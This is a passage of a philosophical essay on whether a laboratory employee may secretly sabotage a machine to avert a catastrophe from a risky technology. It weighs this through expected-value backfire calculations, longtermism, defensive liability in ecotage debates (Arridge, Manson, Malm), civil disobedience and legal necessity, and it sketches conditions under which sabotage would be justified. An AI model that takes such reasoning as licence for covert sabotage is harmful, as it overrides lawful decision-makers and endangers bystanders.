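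### Supreme emergency and dirty hands

The American political theorist Michael Walzer proposed a very high threshold for justifying the worst acts of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that the Allies were justified in deliberately bombing civilians in German cities early in the Second World War because a Nazi victory was so likely and would have been so terrible, a situation he called a supreme emergency. *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Coady's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says this emergency ended at about the close of 1941. Walzer condemned the later bombing of Germany and all the bombing of Japanese cities, including the atomic attacks, because the emergency no longer existed.

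Walzer never claimed that the emergency made the early bombing innocent. In a 1973 article, he had taken the phrase "dirty hands" from the title of a Jean-Paul Sartre play to describe a political leader who does the right thing and is still guilty of a wrong. In one of his examples, a leader orders the torture of a suspected terrorist, hoping to save hundreds of people. In another, a leader wins an election by promising school building contracts to a corrupt local boss. The second case is hardly an emergency, and Walzer later restricted dirty hands to situations where the survival of a whole community is in danger.

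The idea that a leader should sometimes do wrong sounds contradictory, since it seems to make the same act both wrong and not wrong. Kai Nielsen called it a confusion. He thought a leader who faces two evils should choose the lesser one, and may then feel guilty without being guilty. Absolutists also avoid the contradiction, by denying that the leader should ever do wrong.

Nielsen's answer is simpler than Walzer's, but it leaves out the people harmed by the leader's choice. A family whose house the bombers destroyed has a complaint against them even if the bombing was necessary. Perhaps we can explain the complaint without saying the bombers acted wrongly. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard does nothing wrong, yet she ought to pay for the door. Stephen de Wijze argues that leaders and citizens, including citizens who opposed a dirty-hands decision, owe restitution to its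 victims.

If this is right, the employee could be justified in breaking the machine and still owe the laboratory something for it. Walzer thinks leaders with dirty hands should also suffer a penalty or public shame. Critics such as Neil Levy object that it is unfair to punish someone for doing what she had to do. Whether or not the employee should be punished, she can't easily repay the laboratory while hiding from it. An employee who expected to confess once the danger had passed would take the wrong more seriously than one who planned never to be found.

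Coady criticises Walzer's account of what counts as an emergency. Walzer appeals both to the lives of a community's members and to the survival of its way of life, but these are different. Communities have lived through foreign occupations that changed their customs and took away their freedoms, and it is far from obvious that anyone may slaughter innocent people to prevent such an occupation.

Coady also finds Walzer more generous to governments than to their opponents. When terrorists claimed to have no alternative, Walzer dismissed this as a pretence, but he did not similarly doubt states that said the same. He later conceded that terrorism might be justified against genocide. He favours governments because political leaders exist to protect their communities. That reason applies to a minister who closes the laboratory, and perhaps to the leaders of a threatened foreign state, but not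 to the employee, whom nobody appointed to protect the country.

Only part of Walzer's standard can fairly be applied to her, since he designed it for cases of killing civilians and she is breaking a machine. The part that applies is that a person who pleads necessity should be trying to change the conditions that made the wrong necessary. Coady gives the example of a government that must continue an unjust war for a while to end it safely, and says its plea is hollow unless it also changes the policies that led to the war. An employee who expected to sabotage one machine after another, and did nothing about the regulator, would have a similarly hollow plea.

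Philosophers' examples of emergencies also tend to assume a certainty that real emergencies lack. Henry Shue once allowed that torture might be permissible in an extreme case, but later called the familiar ticking-bomb stories "dreamland". In these stories, we know that there is a bomb, that the prisoner knows where it is, and that torture will make him tell the truth in time. A story in which breaking a machine is sure to prevent a catastrophe has the same defect.

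### What happens when sabotage might backfire

A calculation with invented numbers shows what difference the guarantee makes. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and response A, the employee's sabotage, would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points, from 10 to 9.9 per cent. One thousandth of 8 billion is 8 million, so her act saves 8 million lives in expectation. That figure is an average over the possible outcomes, since her act will almost certainly make no difference but has a small chance of saving everybody.

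Now suppose that the sabotage may backfire, for example because the project moves somewhere more secretive and less careful. If it does, the probability of catastrophe rises by 0.2 points and the expected loss is 16 million lives. Let *q* be the chance of this. The expected number of lives saved, in millions, is then:

8 × (1 − *q*) − 16 × *q* = 8 − 24*q*

The gain falls to zero when *q* is one third, and beyond that point she does more harm than good.

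| Chance of backfire | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 million |
| 20 per cent | 3.2 million |
| One third | 0 |
| 40 per cent | −1.6 million |
| 50 per cent | −4 million |

If she believes the chance of backfire is 20 per cent and it is really 40 per cent, she will expect the act to save 3.2 million people when its expected effect is a loss of 1.6 million. Few people could estimate the chance well enough to rule out that mistake. Whether private sabotage tends to backfire is a separate question.

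The number of people in danger doesn't affect the break-even point, which depends only on the ratio of the benefit to the harm. In a village of 800 people, the same act would save 0.8 lives or cause 1.6 deaths in expectation, and the break-even point would still be one third. When more lives are at stake, a success saves more people, but a failure kills proportionally more.

High stakes make other losses seem trivial. Next to 8 million lives, the price of the machine and the employee's years in prison hardly count, so people who think about enormous dangers can lose patience with ordinary objections to sabotage. But the greater the danger, the more reason they have to worry about whether sabotage would reduce it or increase it.

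Sabotage also has to be better than the alternatives, not only better than doing nothing. Suppose that taking her evidence to ministers would lower the risk by 0.05 points, with no chance of backfiring. That would save 4 million lives in expectation, and sabotage would save more only if its chance of backfiring were below one sixth.

Sabotage could reduce the chance of survival even if catastrophe is nearly certain. A 1 per cent chance of survival must come from somewhere, perhaps from governments reaching an agreement or laboratories taking the danger more seriously, and sabotage could prevent either. Some people argue that the objections to sabotage don't matter in this case because nothing can make things worse. That would be true only if catastrophe were completely certain, and then sabotage couldn't help either.

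The researchers can use the same arithmetic. If they believe their technology would lower the risk of some other catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, for instance by preventing a pandemic, by their estimate the employee's success would mean 8 million more deaths. They could then defend using force to stop her.

### Could the risk of extinction license anything?

The figure of 8 billion leaves out everyone who might live later. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes two views of why extinction is bad. The equivalence view is that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, while the further-loss view is that it is also bad because humanity loses its future. Derek Parfit held that the difference between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace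 and losing 99 per cent.

Longtermists, who give great moral importance to the distant future, often hold a further-loss view. Some estimate that at least 10^58 people could exist if humanity spread through the universe, most of them as digital minds in computer simulations. If their lives counted as much as ours, an act with one chance in 10^50 of saving that future would be worth 100 million lives in expectation. That would exceed any threshold in the torture examples, even though nobody could distinguish so small a chance from zero.

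Torres and other critics therefore charge that longtermism could justify almost any atrocity in the name of survival, a charge Torres made in a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, had earlier written with two longtermists that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of future generations. But in 2021 he warned that a preoccupation with extinction could seem to justify nearly anything that improved our odds. People who don't value a large future population can also misuse the argument if they think their own end is important enough, as members of the Gaia Liberation Front do. Torres mentions this fringe group, which regards humanity as a cancer on the biosphere and wants somebody to exterminate it.

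Many longtermists reply that they accept side constraints, which are limits on what a person may do to others even for the best results. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill writes that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome, and that naive calculations that favour harmful acts are almost never correct in practice. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), urges people who care about existential risk to act with integrity, because a single person who doesn't could damage the whole cause. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill limit one of their main arguments for longtermism to choices that involve no serious side constraints, such as how to spend money on charity.

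These replies show that longtermists need not endorse atrocities, but they don't fully answer the charge. A longtermist whose constraints have thresholds has to explain why 10^58 lives don't cross all of them. She could make some constraints absolute, but few consequentialists would accept that. She could also refuse to let tiny probabilities of vast benefits decide what she does, though it is hard to say which probabilities are too small. MacAskill's doubts about naive calculations are more useful, because they don't depend on how many lives are at stake. Even with 10^58 lives at stake, sabotage with the effects in the table would do more harm than good once the chance of backfire passed one third.

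Rejecting longtermism wouldn't remove the problem. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and doubts that AI is likely to exterminate humanity, but also believes that the violent death of more than 8 billion people would be unimaginably terrible. Anyone who agrees about those deaths can calculate that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about 8 million lives in expectation. So an argument from huge stakes doesn't depend on counting future digital minds, and neither does the reply that the same stakes make mistakes worse.

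### When a mistaken belief excuses

Suppose the employee breaks the machine because she sincerely believes that doing so will save lives, but she has misread the danger or makes it worse. We may have reason to blame her less than an ordinary vandal.

She has made this kind of mistake if the evidence supported a risk much lower than 10 per cent, or if her act was never likely to help. If the evidence did support 10 per cent, she was right about the risk even if the technology would have turned out harmless, just as someone who wears a seat belt isn't mistaken when the car doesn't crash.

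How far the mistake excuses her depends mainly on how she came to make it. A nurse who gives a patient poison because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle may deserve no blame, while one who didn't read the label deserves a good deal, though less than one who meant to kill. The employee is like the first nurse if she relied on a faulty instrument that her colleagues also trusted, and more like the second if she relied on a rumour and avoided the one colleague who could have corrected it. Having little time also helps excuse her, because a person with ten minutes to decide can check less than one with three months.

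A saboteur might be right about all the facts but wrong about ethics, for example by believing that a large enough danger permits anything. Philosophers disagree about whether this excuses her. Gideon Rosen argues that people aren't to blame for acting on moral ignorance if they aren't to blame for the ignorance itself, while Elizabeth Harman argues that such ignorance is usually no excuse. Harman's view seems better for a saboteur who has heard the objections and dismissed them, but harsh for one who grew up in a closed group that taught her sabotage was a duty.

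None of this makes her act permissible. As Dewey remarked, a means should be judged by the objective grounds for expecting it to work, and a person can be sincere without having any. If sincere belief were enough, people who never checked their beliefs would be permitted to do more than people who did. The careless employee could break the machine, for example, while a colleague who had noticed a flaw in the evidence would have to leave it alone.

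The owner also has a claim against her, however sincere she was. He lost his machine through no fault of his own, and she should pay for it if she can, even if she was no more to blame than the first nurse.

An excuse of this kind can't help someone who is still deciding what to do. The employee can't plan to break the machine on the ground that people will forgive her if she is wrong. If she suspects that she may be wrong, she has a reason to check again, and she loses much of her excuse if she doesn't.

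## Can sabotage count as defending other people?

A passer-by may knock the knife from an attacker's hand without official authority and without proving that the world will be better overall. She is justified if the attacker has no right to stab anyone and she uses no more force than she needs. Some philosophers defend private sabotage in the same way. If they are right, the employee in the Laboratory case might be justified, not merely excused, without any legal power and without relying only on the size of the catastrophe.

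### What makes defence permissible

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and an engineer diverts it onto a side-track, where it kills one workman. If she acts rightly, it is because five deaths are so much worse than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) calls this a lesser-evil justification. Threshold deontologists offer justifications of this kind. The workman still had his right not to be killed, so many people think someone owes compensation for his death.

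A jealous man who tries to murder someone is in a different position. His victim may kill him to survive, even though one person dies either way. The attacker may not fight back, and he has no grounds to complain or claim compensation. Philosophers say he is liable to defensive harm, meaning that he has lost his right against it, or perhaps never had one in such a situation.

If the laboratory's owner were liable to lose the machine, breaking it would not wrong him, and the employee would not owe him a new one. But a defender has to meet several conditions:

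1. Someone poses an unjust threat, which means a threat to people who are not themselves liable to it.
2. The person who bears the defensive harm is liable to it.
3. The harm is necessary, because no less harmful option open to the defender would work about as reliably.
4. The harm is proportionate to the threat.
5. On the traditional view, the threat is imminent.

Using a flamethrower to kill a woman who is about to slap you is disproportionate, even if nothing else would stop her. The proportionality test is much stricter for harm to bystanders. If you throw a grenade at an attacker and it also wounds a stranger, the good you do must considerably outweigh the stranger's injury, because the stranger has lost none of his rights.

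Legal theorists disagree about whether a threat must be imminent to justify defensive force. This requirement has the same problem as Arendt's remark about distant ends. A prisoner whose captor plans to kill her on Friday may surely knock him down on Monday if she will get no other chance. Critics of the requirement conclude that imminence matters only as evidence that force is necessary, and would ask instead whether this is the last good opportunity to avert the harm.

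### Arridge's argument against the oil companies

Arridge uses the ethics of defence to justify what he calls ecotage, the destruction of property for environmental ends. His argument has five premises:

1. Runaway climate change will severely harm many present and future people.
2. Certain "climate aggressors", such as oil companies, contribute enormously to it, and do so wrongly and culpably.
3. Anyone who wrongly and culpably harms others becomes liable to effective and proportionate defensive harm.
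4. The victims, or people acting for them, may inflict that harm unless something else counts against it.
5. Sabotaging an aggressor's property can be both effective and proportionate.

He concludes that ecotage is *pro tanto* justified when it is effective and proportionate defence.

The first premise raises a puzzle about future people. Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so many people who suffer from a hotter climate in 2150 would never have existed under a different policy. This makes it hard to explain how we have made them worse off. Arridge lists several possible solutions and doesn't choose between them. The puzzle need not arise in the Laboratory case, because the technology could kill people who are already alive.

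Most of the argument depends on the second premise. Arridge treats a company as an agent because its board makes decisions that belong to the company, not to any one director. He cites a report that attributes 71 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in recent decades to 100 companies. He argues that customers' demand for fuel does not excuse the largest companies, because they have long known about the harm, could have moved to cleaner alternatives, and lobbied against laws that would have made them do so. He adds that they cannot claim the economic system left them no choice, because they helped to shape it.

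To support the third premise, Arridge imagines that Bob attacks you and will break your arm unless you break his little finger. You may break it, and Bob has no complaint. But if breaking his finger would do enormous harm to a bystander, you may not, even though Bob is just as liable. This is why the argument yields only a *pro tanto* justification.

Arridge also replaces the necessity condition with a weaker one that he calls efficacy. Suppose an attacker is so ticklish that you could stop him by tickling his cheek with a feather instead of hitting him very hard. A strict necessity condition would forbid the blow. Arridge objects that you could hardly know about the ticklishness, and that the feather might fail anyway. He thinks peaceful protest and gradual reform might likewise be gentler than ecotage but less likely to work, so their existence need not rule it out.

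This helps Arridge less than he suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plausible necessity condition already covers only options that the defender has evidence of, and takes their chances of success into account. Killing an attacker may count as necessary if it has a 90 per cent chance of saving you and breaking his arm has a 10 per cent chance, but perhaps not if breaking his arm has a 70 per cent chance. Ordinary necessity therefore permits the blow in Arridge's example. But a saboteur can't treat a lawsuit or a whistleblowing channel like the feather, because everybody knows that these options exist.

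Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that culpable aggressors forfeit certain rights even against unnecessary force, while innocent aggressors forfeit only their right against necessary force. But he separates whether force wrongs the aggressor from whether it is justified. Sabotage might therefore not wrong a culpable oil company but still be unjustified.

### Manson on defence in a democracy

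Arridge focuses on what the owner has done, while Manson gives more attention to the democratic objection that a saboteur imposes her own judgement on everyone else. Manson answers that she may impose it only to protect a value that nobody may reject. Basic human rights qualify, because a majority vote can't make it acceptable to violate them. An activist's belief that animals and humans have the same right to life does not qualify, though preventing needless animal suffering may.

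The rest of Manson's argument extends the permission to destroy an attacker's weapon to sabotage that prevents greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions can endanger lives, as a weapon does, so preventing them can be what just war theorists call a just cause. The saboteur must also have a reasonable chance of success, avoid disproportionate harm and have no milder means available.

Finally, she may target property but never people. Manson thinks killing would almost never be necessary, because someone could instead disable the objects polluters use. He also thinks killing would be disproportionate, since it would frighten the public and encourage imitators. He writes that if nobody can defend this line between property and people, all eco-sabotage ought to be impermissible, because it would legitimise murder.

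Manson applies his conditions to the case of two American activists who damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline during its construction. They said they had first tried public hearings, petitions, boycotts and civil disobedience. They injured nobody, though they may have put emergency workers at risk. They received prison sentences of eight and six years.

Manson thinks they were justified if holding back the oil saved lives and prevented suffering. It is much harder to show this than to show that they delayed the pipeline. He concludes that one can make a case for them, though not a straightforward one, and that less dramatic acts are always preferable.

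### Malm's political case and its critics

Much of the recent interest in ecotage comes from *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), a book by Andreas Malm, a professor of human ecology in Sweden. According to Robeyns (2022), in *What to do about climate change (3)*, Malm thinks the climate movement needs a more radical wing because the crisis worsens every year while the movement keeps to the same peaceful tactics. Malm opposes violence intended to hurt or kill people, according to Farsight's *The Ethics of Ecological Sabotage*.

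In *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?*, Malm and Sherrell take opposite sides. Malm calls such sabotage self-defence, or perhaps humanitarian intervention, and compares fossil fuels to projectiles fired at humanity, above all at the global South. Sherrell answers that destroying property would make the environmental movement less able to bring about change. Malm's comparison conveys the harm well, but it leaves out the benefits of fossil fuels, such as heating homes.

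*In Defense of Sabotage* (Malm, 2023) replies to the British columnist George Monbiot, who had argued that activists should use militant tactics only if they are confident of success. Malm points out that the enslaved people who rose in Haiti in 1791 had no such confidence. He thinks activists need only know that existing tactics have been insufficient and have reasons to believe that escalation can help.

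Malm is right that defenders need not be certain of winning. But the rebels in Haiti knew slavery was harming them and were unsure only whether they could end it, whereas the laboratory's employee doesn't know whether there will be a disaster or whether she can prevent one. Malm's first requirement also does little to support his second. A failed medicine gives a patient a reason to try something else, but it doesn't show that a particular operation would help. In *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?*, Battistoni (2022) finds it "oddly comforting" to think that sabotage would succeed where existing movements have failed.

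Some philosophers think hopeless resistance can also be permissible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man surrounded by killers can shoot one or two of them but has almost no chance of surviving. Many people would say he may shoot, perhaps because he is defending his honour when he can't defend his life. That reasoning is harder to apply to someone who damages property on behalf of strangers, most of whom will never hear of it. If her act protects nobody, she has little else to justify the damage.

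The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Don’t More Climate Activists Turn to Sabotage?* (2025) contrasts the climate movement with workers who occupied US car plants in 1936 and 1937. The workers had to change the minds of a few employers, whereas fossil fuels are part of everyday life worldwide. Even successful sabotage might raise energy prices and provoke a backlash, and climate policy needs lasting public support. Malm could answer that these are reasons to choose targets carefully, since he wants the burden to fall on the rich rather than ordinary people.

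Malm also describes the owners of the most polluting property as the class enemy. This is a poor test of liability, because liability depends on what a particular person or company has done. Farsight asks who would decide whose property is a legitimate target, and Malm's label gives that person very wide discretion. In *How Not to Defend Blowing Up a Pipeline*, Scheuerman (2023) accuses Malm of caricaturing non-violent protest, but is more disturbed by what he sees as Malm's tendency to support authoritarian answers to the climate crisis.

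### Objections to defensive sabotage

A small share in a great wrong can be enough to make someone liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a villain holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, although 100 litres are enough to drown her. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems that she may kill one of them if that is her only way to escape. A company could therefore be liable even if its own site adds only a tiny amount to the world's emissions.

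Sabotage may still be pointless if the target contributes only a little to the harm. If the victim knocked away only one helper's jug, the other 109 litres would still drown her. Likewise, closing one site would not prevent the harm if other sites increased their output. Manson replies that the sabotage might be a necessary part of a larger strategy. That is possible, but the saboteur would then have to show that the strategy exists and that other people are doing their parts.

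People may also depend on the property the saboteur damages. If the damage raises fuel prices, the poorest are likely to suffer most. Arridge suggests that the saboteur may not be responsible for this, because many decisions by governments and businesses come between the damage and the price rise. He shouldn't rely on this reply, since many decisions also come between an oil company's actions and a drought. If these decisions relieve the saboteur of responsibility, they must relieve the company of some too.

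He also replies that a temporary harm to people now may matter less than a far greater benefit to future generations. But this is a lesser-evil argument, so it again requires the sabotage to have a large and reliable benefit. The saboteur had hoped to avoid that requirement by showing that the owner was liable.

Damaged equipment can also injure people. Arridge thinks careful planning could make the risk acceptable in some cases, while Manson condemns acts that put life at excessive risk. As with double effect, the saboteur can't justify the risk just by not intending harm. People don't become liable just because they are on the company's payroll. A cleaner or firefighter is normally a bystander, so the stricter proportionality test applies to any risk the saboteur imposes on them.

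Manson treats sabotage as a last resort. He notes that companies plan many destructive projects long in advance, which leaves time for public debate, though irreversible damage may sometimes come before any institution can act. It can be hard to tell when lawful means have run out. Campaigners who lose a vote can't treat the defeat alone as proof that voting doesn't work. They have a better case if officials refused to consider the evidence, or if a court could rule only after the damage was done.

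Manson's reply to the democratic objection works best when a majority votes to violate somebody's rights, but it doesn't help much when citizens agree about rights and disagree about the facts. For example, everyone at the laboratory may accept that needlessly endangering lives is wrong and still dispute the 10 per cent estimate.

Some of the people in danger, such as children and foreigners, had no vote on the matter. This weakens the democratic case for letting the work continue, but it doesn't make the employee their representative.

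### When the harm is only possible

The technology in the Laboratory case will probably not cause a disaster, whereas further emissions add to warming. But defence against a mere risk can be permissible. Imagine a man who loads one bullet into a ten-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder and aims at a stranger. You may knock the gun away, although it probably would not have fired. The man wrongs the stranger by exposing her to the risk for no good reason.

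The researchers do have a reason for their work, which makes them harder to judge. Most philosophers of defence ask what is permissible given all the facts, including those nobody knows. In a standard case, a homeowner aims a shotgun at a stranded motorist because she mistakes him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer she has seen on the news. Her mistake is reasonable, but many philosophers think that she, not the motorist, is liable to defensive harm.

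If the technology is in fact harmless, the employee is in a similar position to the homeowner. She may have judged the risk correctly, but she has damaged a machine that was never going to hurt anyone. Its owner had not lost his right to it, unless imposing the risk was itself wrong, as it was for the man with the revolver.

Arridge's argument also requires a culpable aggressor. The researchers may believe, on good evidence, that their work makes a catastrophe less likely, perhaps because a careless rival would otherwise develop the technology first. If they are right, they aren't aggressors, and sabotaging their work would endanger the people the employee wants to save.

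If the researchers are reasonable but wrong, whether they are liable depends on the theory of liability. Some philosophers hold that only a culpable person can be liable, so the researchers would not be. Jeff McMahan disagrees, and gives the example of a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and is about to kill someone. She isn't to blame, but she chose to drive knowing it was risky, so McMahan thinks she should bear the harm of stopping the car. By that standard, researchers who know about a 10 per cent estimate and go ahead would be liable if their work does threaten people.

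Jonathan Quong replies that the driver keeps her rights because careful driving is a justified practice despite its risks. The researchers could use this reply only if a 10 per cent chance of killing very many people could also be part of a justified practice. That would be hard to defend, even if the benefits were large.

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls people "minimally responsible" for a threat if they justifiably but mistakenly believed that a risky activity would do no wrongful harm. Much of the debate about such people is about whether killing them is permissible. Someone could reasonably deny that the researchers are liable to be killed, or even hurt, and still think the laboratory is liable to lose a machine.

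### Shared responsibility and benefits

Other people contribute to the danger the researchers create. Investors pay for the work, suppliers provide equipment, and the regulator lets it continue. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one woman makes arrows, a second woman poisons them, and a man fires them. It seems the victim could justifiably defend herself against either woman if she couldn't reach the man. Some philosophers think it takes more to make indirect contributors liable, but few would say that only the man can be liable.

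The employee has also contributed to the danger by working at the laboratory. Many philosophers hold that harm to a person who is liable should count for less than harm to one who isn't. She therefore can't reject a lawful option simply because she would lose something by it. If a formal complaint would stop the work but lead to her losing her job, her part in the danger would be a reason to accept that loss before imposing one on the owner.

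The technology may also have benefits. If it would have led to a treatment for a fatal disease, breaking the machine could lead to the deaths of patients, who are bystanders. Arridge can say that oil companies have long had cleaner alternatives, but there may be no other source of the treatment. Delaying the work briefly would harm patients less than ending it permanently, though it might also do less to prevent a disaster.

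Some of the people in danger may prefer to take the risk. Several philosophers believe that a rescuer may not defend people who validly refuse her help. Jonathan Parry proposes that when a threat affects many people, the rescuer should leave out the benefit to those who refuse and ask whether defending the rest would still be proportionate. If half the public wanted the technology despite the danger, the employee could count only the lives of the other half. With very many people at risk, sabotage might still be proportionate.

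### Does the employee's act pass?

Response A, the employee's secret sabotage, does badly on the facts given, though some of its failures are failures of proof.

| Condition | The case as it stands | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust threat | Arguable, since the risk is grave but the researchers may have good reasons | No adequate justification for imposing the risk |
| Liability | Not shown | Managers who knowingly hide the danger, or a real threat and a theory like McMahan's |
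| Chance of success | Unknown | A delay that somebody can use, and no rival ready to take over |
| Necessity | Not met | No milder option with a similar chance of success |
| Proportionality | Probably met for a liable owner, unclear for bystanders | No injuries, and benefits that are small or merely delayed |
| Imminence or last chance | Not met | An irreversible step that nobody else can stop in time |

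The defence argument fails most clearly on necessity, as Aquinas's argument from need did. The employee could still go to ministers, a court or the press, or join the open blockade, and nothing in the case shows that these options would be less effective than sabotage. Even if they proved weak, she would have no reason to resort to sabotage before trying them unless time was running out.

Suppose instead that the managers discover that the danger is far greater than 10 per cent and hide the results from the regulator. The employee reports them and is ignored, and tonight the laboratory will take a step that nobody can reverse. Disabling the machine would hurt no one and would delay the work for the few days the regulator needs to examine the results. No rival is close behind, and patients would lose only those few days. She would then meet every condition and could justify disabling the machine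 as the defence of others.

The employee's opponents could no longer appeal to the regulator's earlier decision, because the managers had obtained it by concealing the evidence. But if the regulator then studied the results and still let the work continue, she could not justify disabling the machine again on the same grounds, because nobody would be hiding anything from the people responsible for the decision.

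## May people break a law that permits the danger, and will a court accept their reasons?

Someone who has failed to persuade the regulator can still break the law openly and wait for the police. This kind of civil disobedience falls between obeying the law and secretly damaging a machine. It is illegal, but the people who practise it say the way they do it makes it legitimate.

The best-known account of civil disobedience is John Rawls's, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defines it as public, nonviolent and conscientious lawbreaking, usually meant to change a law or policy. The protesters appeal to principles of justice that their fellow citizens already share, not to a religious doctrine or their own interests. They also accept the legal consequences, which Rawls took as a sign that they are sincere and still respect the legal system as a whole. He was writing about nearly just societies,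 and thought people under a thoroughly unjust regime might be free to do much more.

An act can fit this definition and still be unjustified. Rawls added that the injustice should be substantial and clear, and that the protesters should normally have tried legal appeals in good faith first. He also worried that respect for the law might collapse if every group with an equally good complaint broke the law at once, so the groups may have to take turns.

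The open blockade in the Laboratory case can meet most of these conditions if the group damages nothing and lets the police remove it. The regulator has declined to act, so at least one ordinary appeal has failed.

The requirement that the injustice be clear is harder to meet. Rawls thought civil disobedience suited violations of basic liberties better than unfair economic policies. Anyone can see that a minority has lost the vote, but it takes a lot of evidence and argument to show that a tax system is unjust. A 10 per cent estimate of catastrophe is more like the tax case, because it also takes a lot of evidence and argument to support.

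Rawls also thought of civil disobedience as a way of addressing the public, and he thought it may warn people but shouldn't threaten them. A blockade that lasts an afternoon can serve as a warning, but one that keeps researchers out for a year is just a way of stopping their work, even if the blockaders are polite.

Secret sabotage doesn't fit the account, because the employee neither acts publicly nor accepts punishment. Even if she confessed the next morning, her act would have worked by disabling the machine rather than by persuading anyone.

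### Disobedience that isn't civil

The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks her colleagues have been too attached to civility. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she calls disobedience uncivil if it is covert, evasive, anonymous, violent or deliberately offensive, and argues that it can be permissible and even a duty, including in a broadly legitimate democracy. She argues that the duties people often cite as reasons to obey the law, which are to treat one another justly and fairly and to help those in danger, can also require us to resist when the law causes injustice or forbids us to help. Americans who secretly helped enslaved people escape had no reason to tell the slave-catchers what they were doing, and standing trial would only have ended their work.

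This example shows that secrecy isn't always a fault. It supports the employee's case less because the harm in it was certain, as in Malm's example of Haiti. Delmas also sets limits on uncivil resisters. She expects them to respect other people's basic interests and to do no more harm than they need to.

A follower of Rawls could also reply that openness protects other people, not just the protester's good name. If a woman breaks a machine and waits beside it, the managers know who did it and why, and a jury can tell her she was wrong. If she disappears, the managers have to suspect the whole staff. Having to accept punishment also deters people who are only half convinced, though not fanatics.

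Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) defines civil disobedience more broadly than Rawls does, as a deliberate breach of the law meant to communicate a sincere and serious conviction. The protesters don't have to announce the breach beforehand, avoid all force or welcome their punishment, but they mustn't try to evade responsibility for it. An employee who disabled the machine at night and published a signed explanation in the morning might qualify.

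Brownlee thinks people like this deserve a defence in court. She proposes an excuse based on the demands of deep conviction and a justification based on necessity, which she ties to basic human needs, but judges have accepted much less.

### The elements of legal necessity

A defendant who pleads necessity says that she broke the law to avoid something worse. The classic example is stealing food to avoid starving.

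A recent case from California shows how much a defendant has to prove. Wayne Hsiung, who co-founded an animal rights network, had organised a mass entry to an egg farm in 2018 and advised activists who entered a duck farm in 2019. The appeal court's opinion in *People v. Hsiung*, which animallaw.info (2026) publishes, lists six requirements. A defendant must offer evidence that:

1. he was trying to stop something seriously bad from happening;
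2. he had no other adequate way to stop it;
3. the danger he caused was no greater than the one he averted;
4. he sincerely believed that he had to break the law;
5. a reasonable person could have believed the same; and
6. he had not played a large part in causing the emergency himself.

If evidence for any one of the six requirements is missing, the judge may refuse to let the jury consider necessity. An employee who helped build the machine could have trouble meeting the last requirement.

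**Grave and imminent harm.** California judges also require an emergency. Hsiung's group had investigated the egg farm for almost two years, consulted a vet and a law professor, and trained its members, and the court concluded that he wasn't responding to an emergency. This reasoning puts careful people at a disadvantage, because a danger can still be urgent after long preparation, and a defendant who acted on impulse would struggle to show that his belief was reasonable.

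Other legal codes are less strict about how soon the harm must be expected. The American Law Institute published its Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, and section 3.02, on the choice of evils, does not separately require that the harm be imminent. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code requires a present danger, but German lawyers count a lasting danger as present if it could turn into harm at any moment. An employee with one last chance to prevent deaths many years away would therefore have a better argument under the Model Penal Code, and perhaps in Germany, than in California.

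**No legal alternative.** Hsiung said he had contacted the authorities dozens of times. The court replied that he hadn't filed a sworn complaint with a magistrate, who would have had to issue a search warrant if satisfied that there was reason to believe the complaint. A defendant who has complained many times can therefore still fail this requirement by overlooking the one procedure designed for the problem.

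But a complaint can be pointless. In a 1974 case that the court discusses, *People v. Lovercamp*, a prisoner said she had escaped because other inmates were about to attack her sexually. The judges held that such a prisoner could plead necessity if earlier complaints had been futile, provided she used no violence and reported to the authorities as soon as she was safe. Under a similar test, a saboteur who stayed in hiding could not plead necessity.

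For a necessity defence to succeed, the illegal act must be likely to prevent the harm. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeal court considered a protest by about thirty people against American aid to El Salvador. They had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, where they chanted, splashed imitation blood around and obstructed the office's work. The judges held that necessity is never a defence for indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law that isn't the object of their protest. They reasoned that blocking a tax office couldn't stop the war, because somebody else would still have to decide to change the policy.

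This requirement is hard for Rawls's protesters to meet, because the more their act works as an appeal to the public, the less directly it affects the danger. Sabotage that stopped a dangerous machine would have a much clearer causal link, though it would be less civil. The court's reasoning about causes therefore doesn't fit such sabotage well, even if its rule against indirect disobedience does.

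**The lesser evil.** Under section 3.02, the harm avoided must be greater than the harm that the law against the offence aims to prevent. The defendant's own values don't decide which is greater. German law has a stricter test with two requirements: the protected interest must substantially outweigh the one the defendant damages, and the act must be an appropriate means. Many lives far outweigh a machine, so a saboteur who could prove the danger would probably meet the first requirement. The second lets German judges reject private force even when the interest it protects is much greater.

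In 2022 a local court in Flensburg accepted a climate protester's plea under section 34. He had occupied a tree to stop it from being cut down. A higher court overturned the acquittal the following year.

A defendant can't use necessity to reopen a question that lawmakers have settled. The judges in *Hsiung* cite the case of a woman who hoarded dozens of cats to save them from euthanasia, which California law allowed. In *Schoon*, the court held that a policy Congress had lawfully adopted couldn't count as a legal harm.

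In the Laboratory case, a court would probably treat the regulator's decision the same way if a statute had given the regulator that choice. The legal position is less clear if lawmakers have never considered the technology, because their silence might mean that they accept the risk or only that they haven't heard of it.

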